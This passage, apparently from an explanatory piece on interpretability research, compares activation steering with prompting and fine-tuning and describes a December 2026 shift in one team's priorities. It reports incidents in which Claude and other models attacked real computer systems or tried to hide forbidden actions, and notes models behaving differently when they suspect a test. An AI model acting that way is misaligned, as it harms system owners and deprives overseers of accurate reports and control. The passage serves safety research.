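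Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In its update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include recent incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team wants to explain such behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and predict how training will affect a model. By this standard, a method succeeds if it finds a cause that investigators can confirm and fix. The NLA work on language switching met this standard, although the fault was fairly harmless.

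Researchers who prefer prompting or fine-tuning apply a stricter test, asking whether steering works better than these methods for similar effort. It did not on AxBench, and OpenAI needed only 120 examples to repair its misaligned model by fine-tuning. To persuade these researchers, steering would have to do better on new inputs, judged by its failures as well as its average result, without a greater loss of ability. It is most likely to do so in tasks where a prompt would defeat the purpose. For example, if an auditor tells a model that it isn't being tested, the model may become more likely to act as though it is, whereas subtracting a vector leaves the prompt unchanged.
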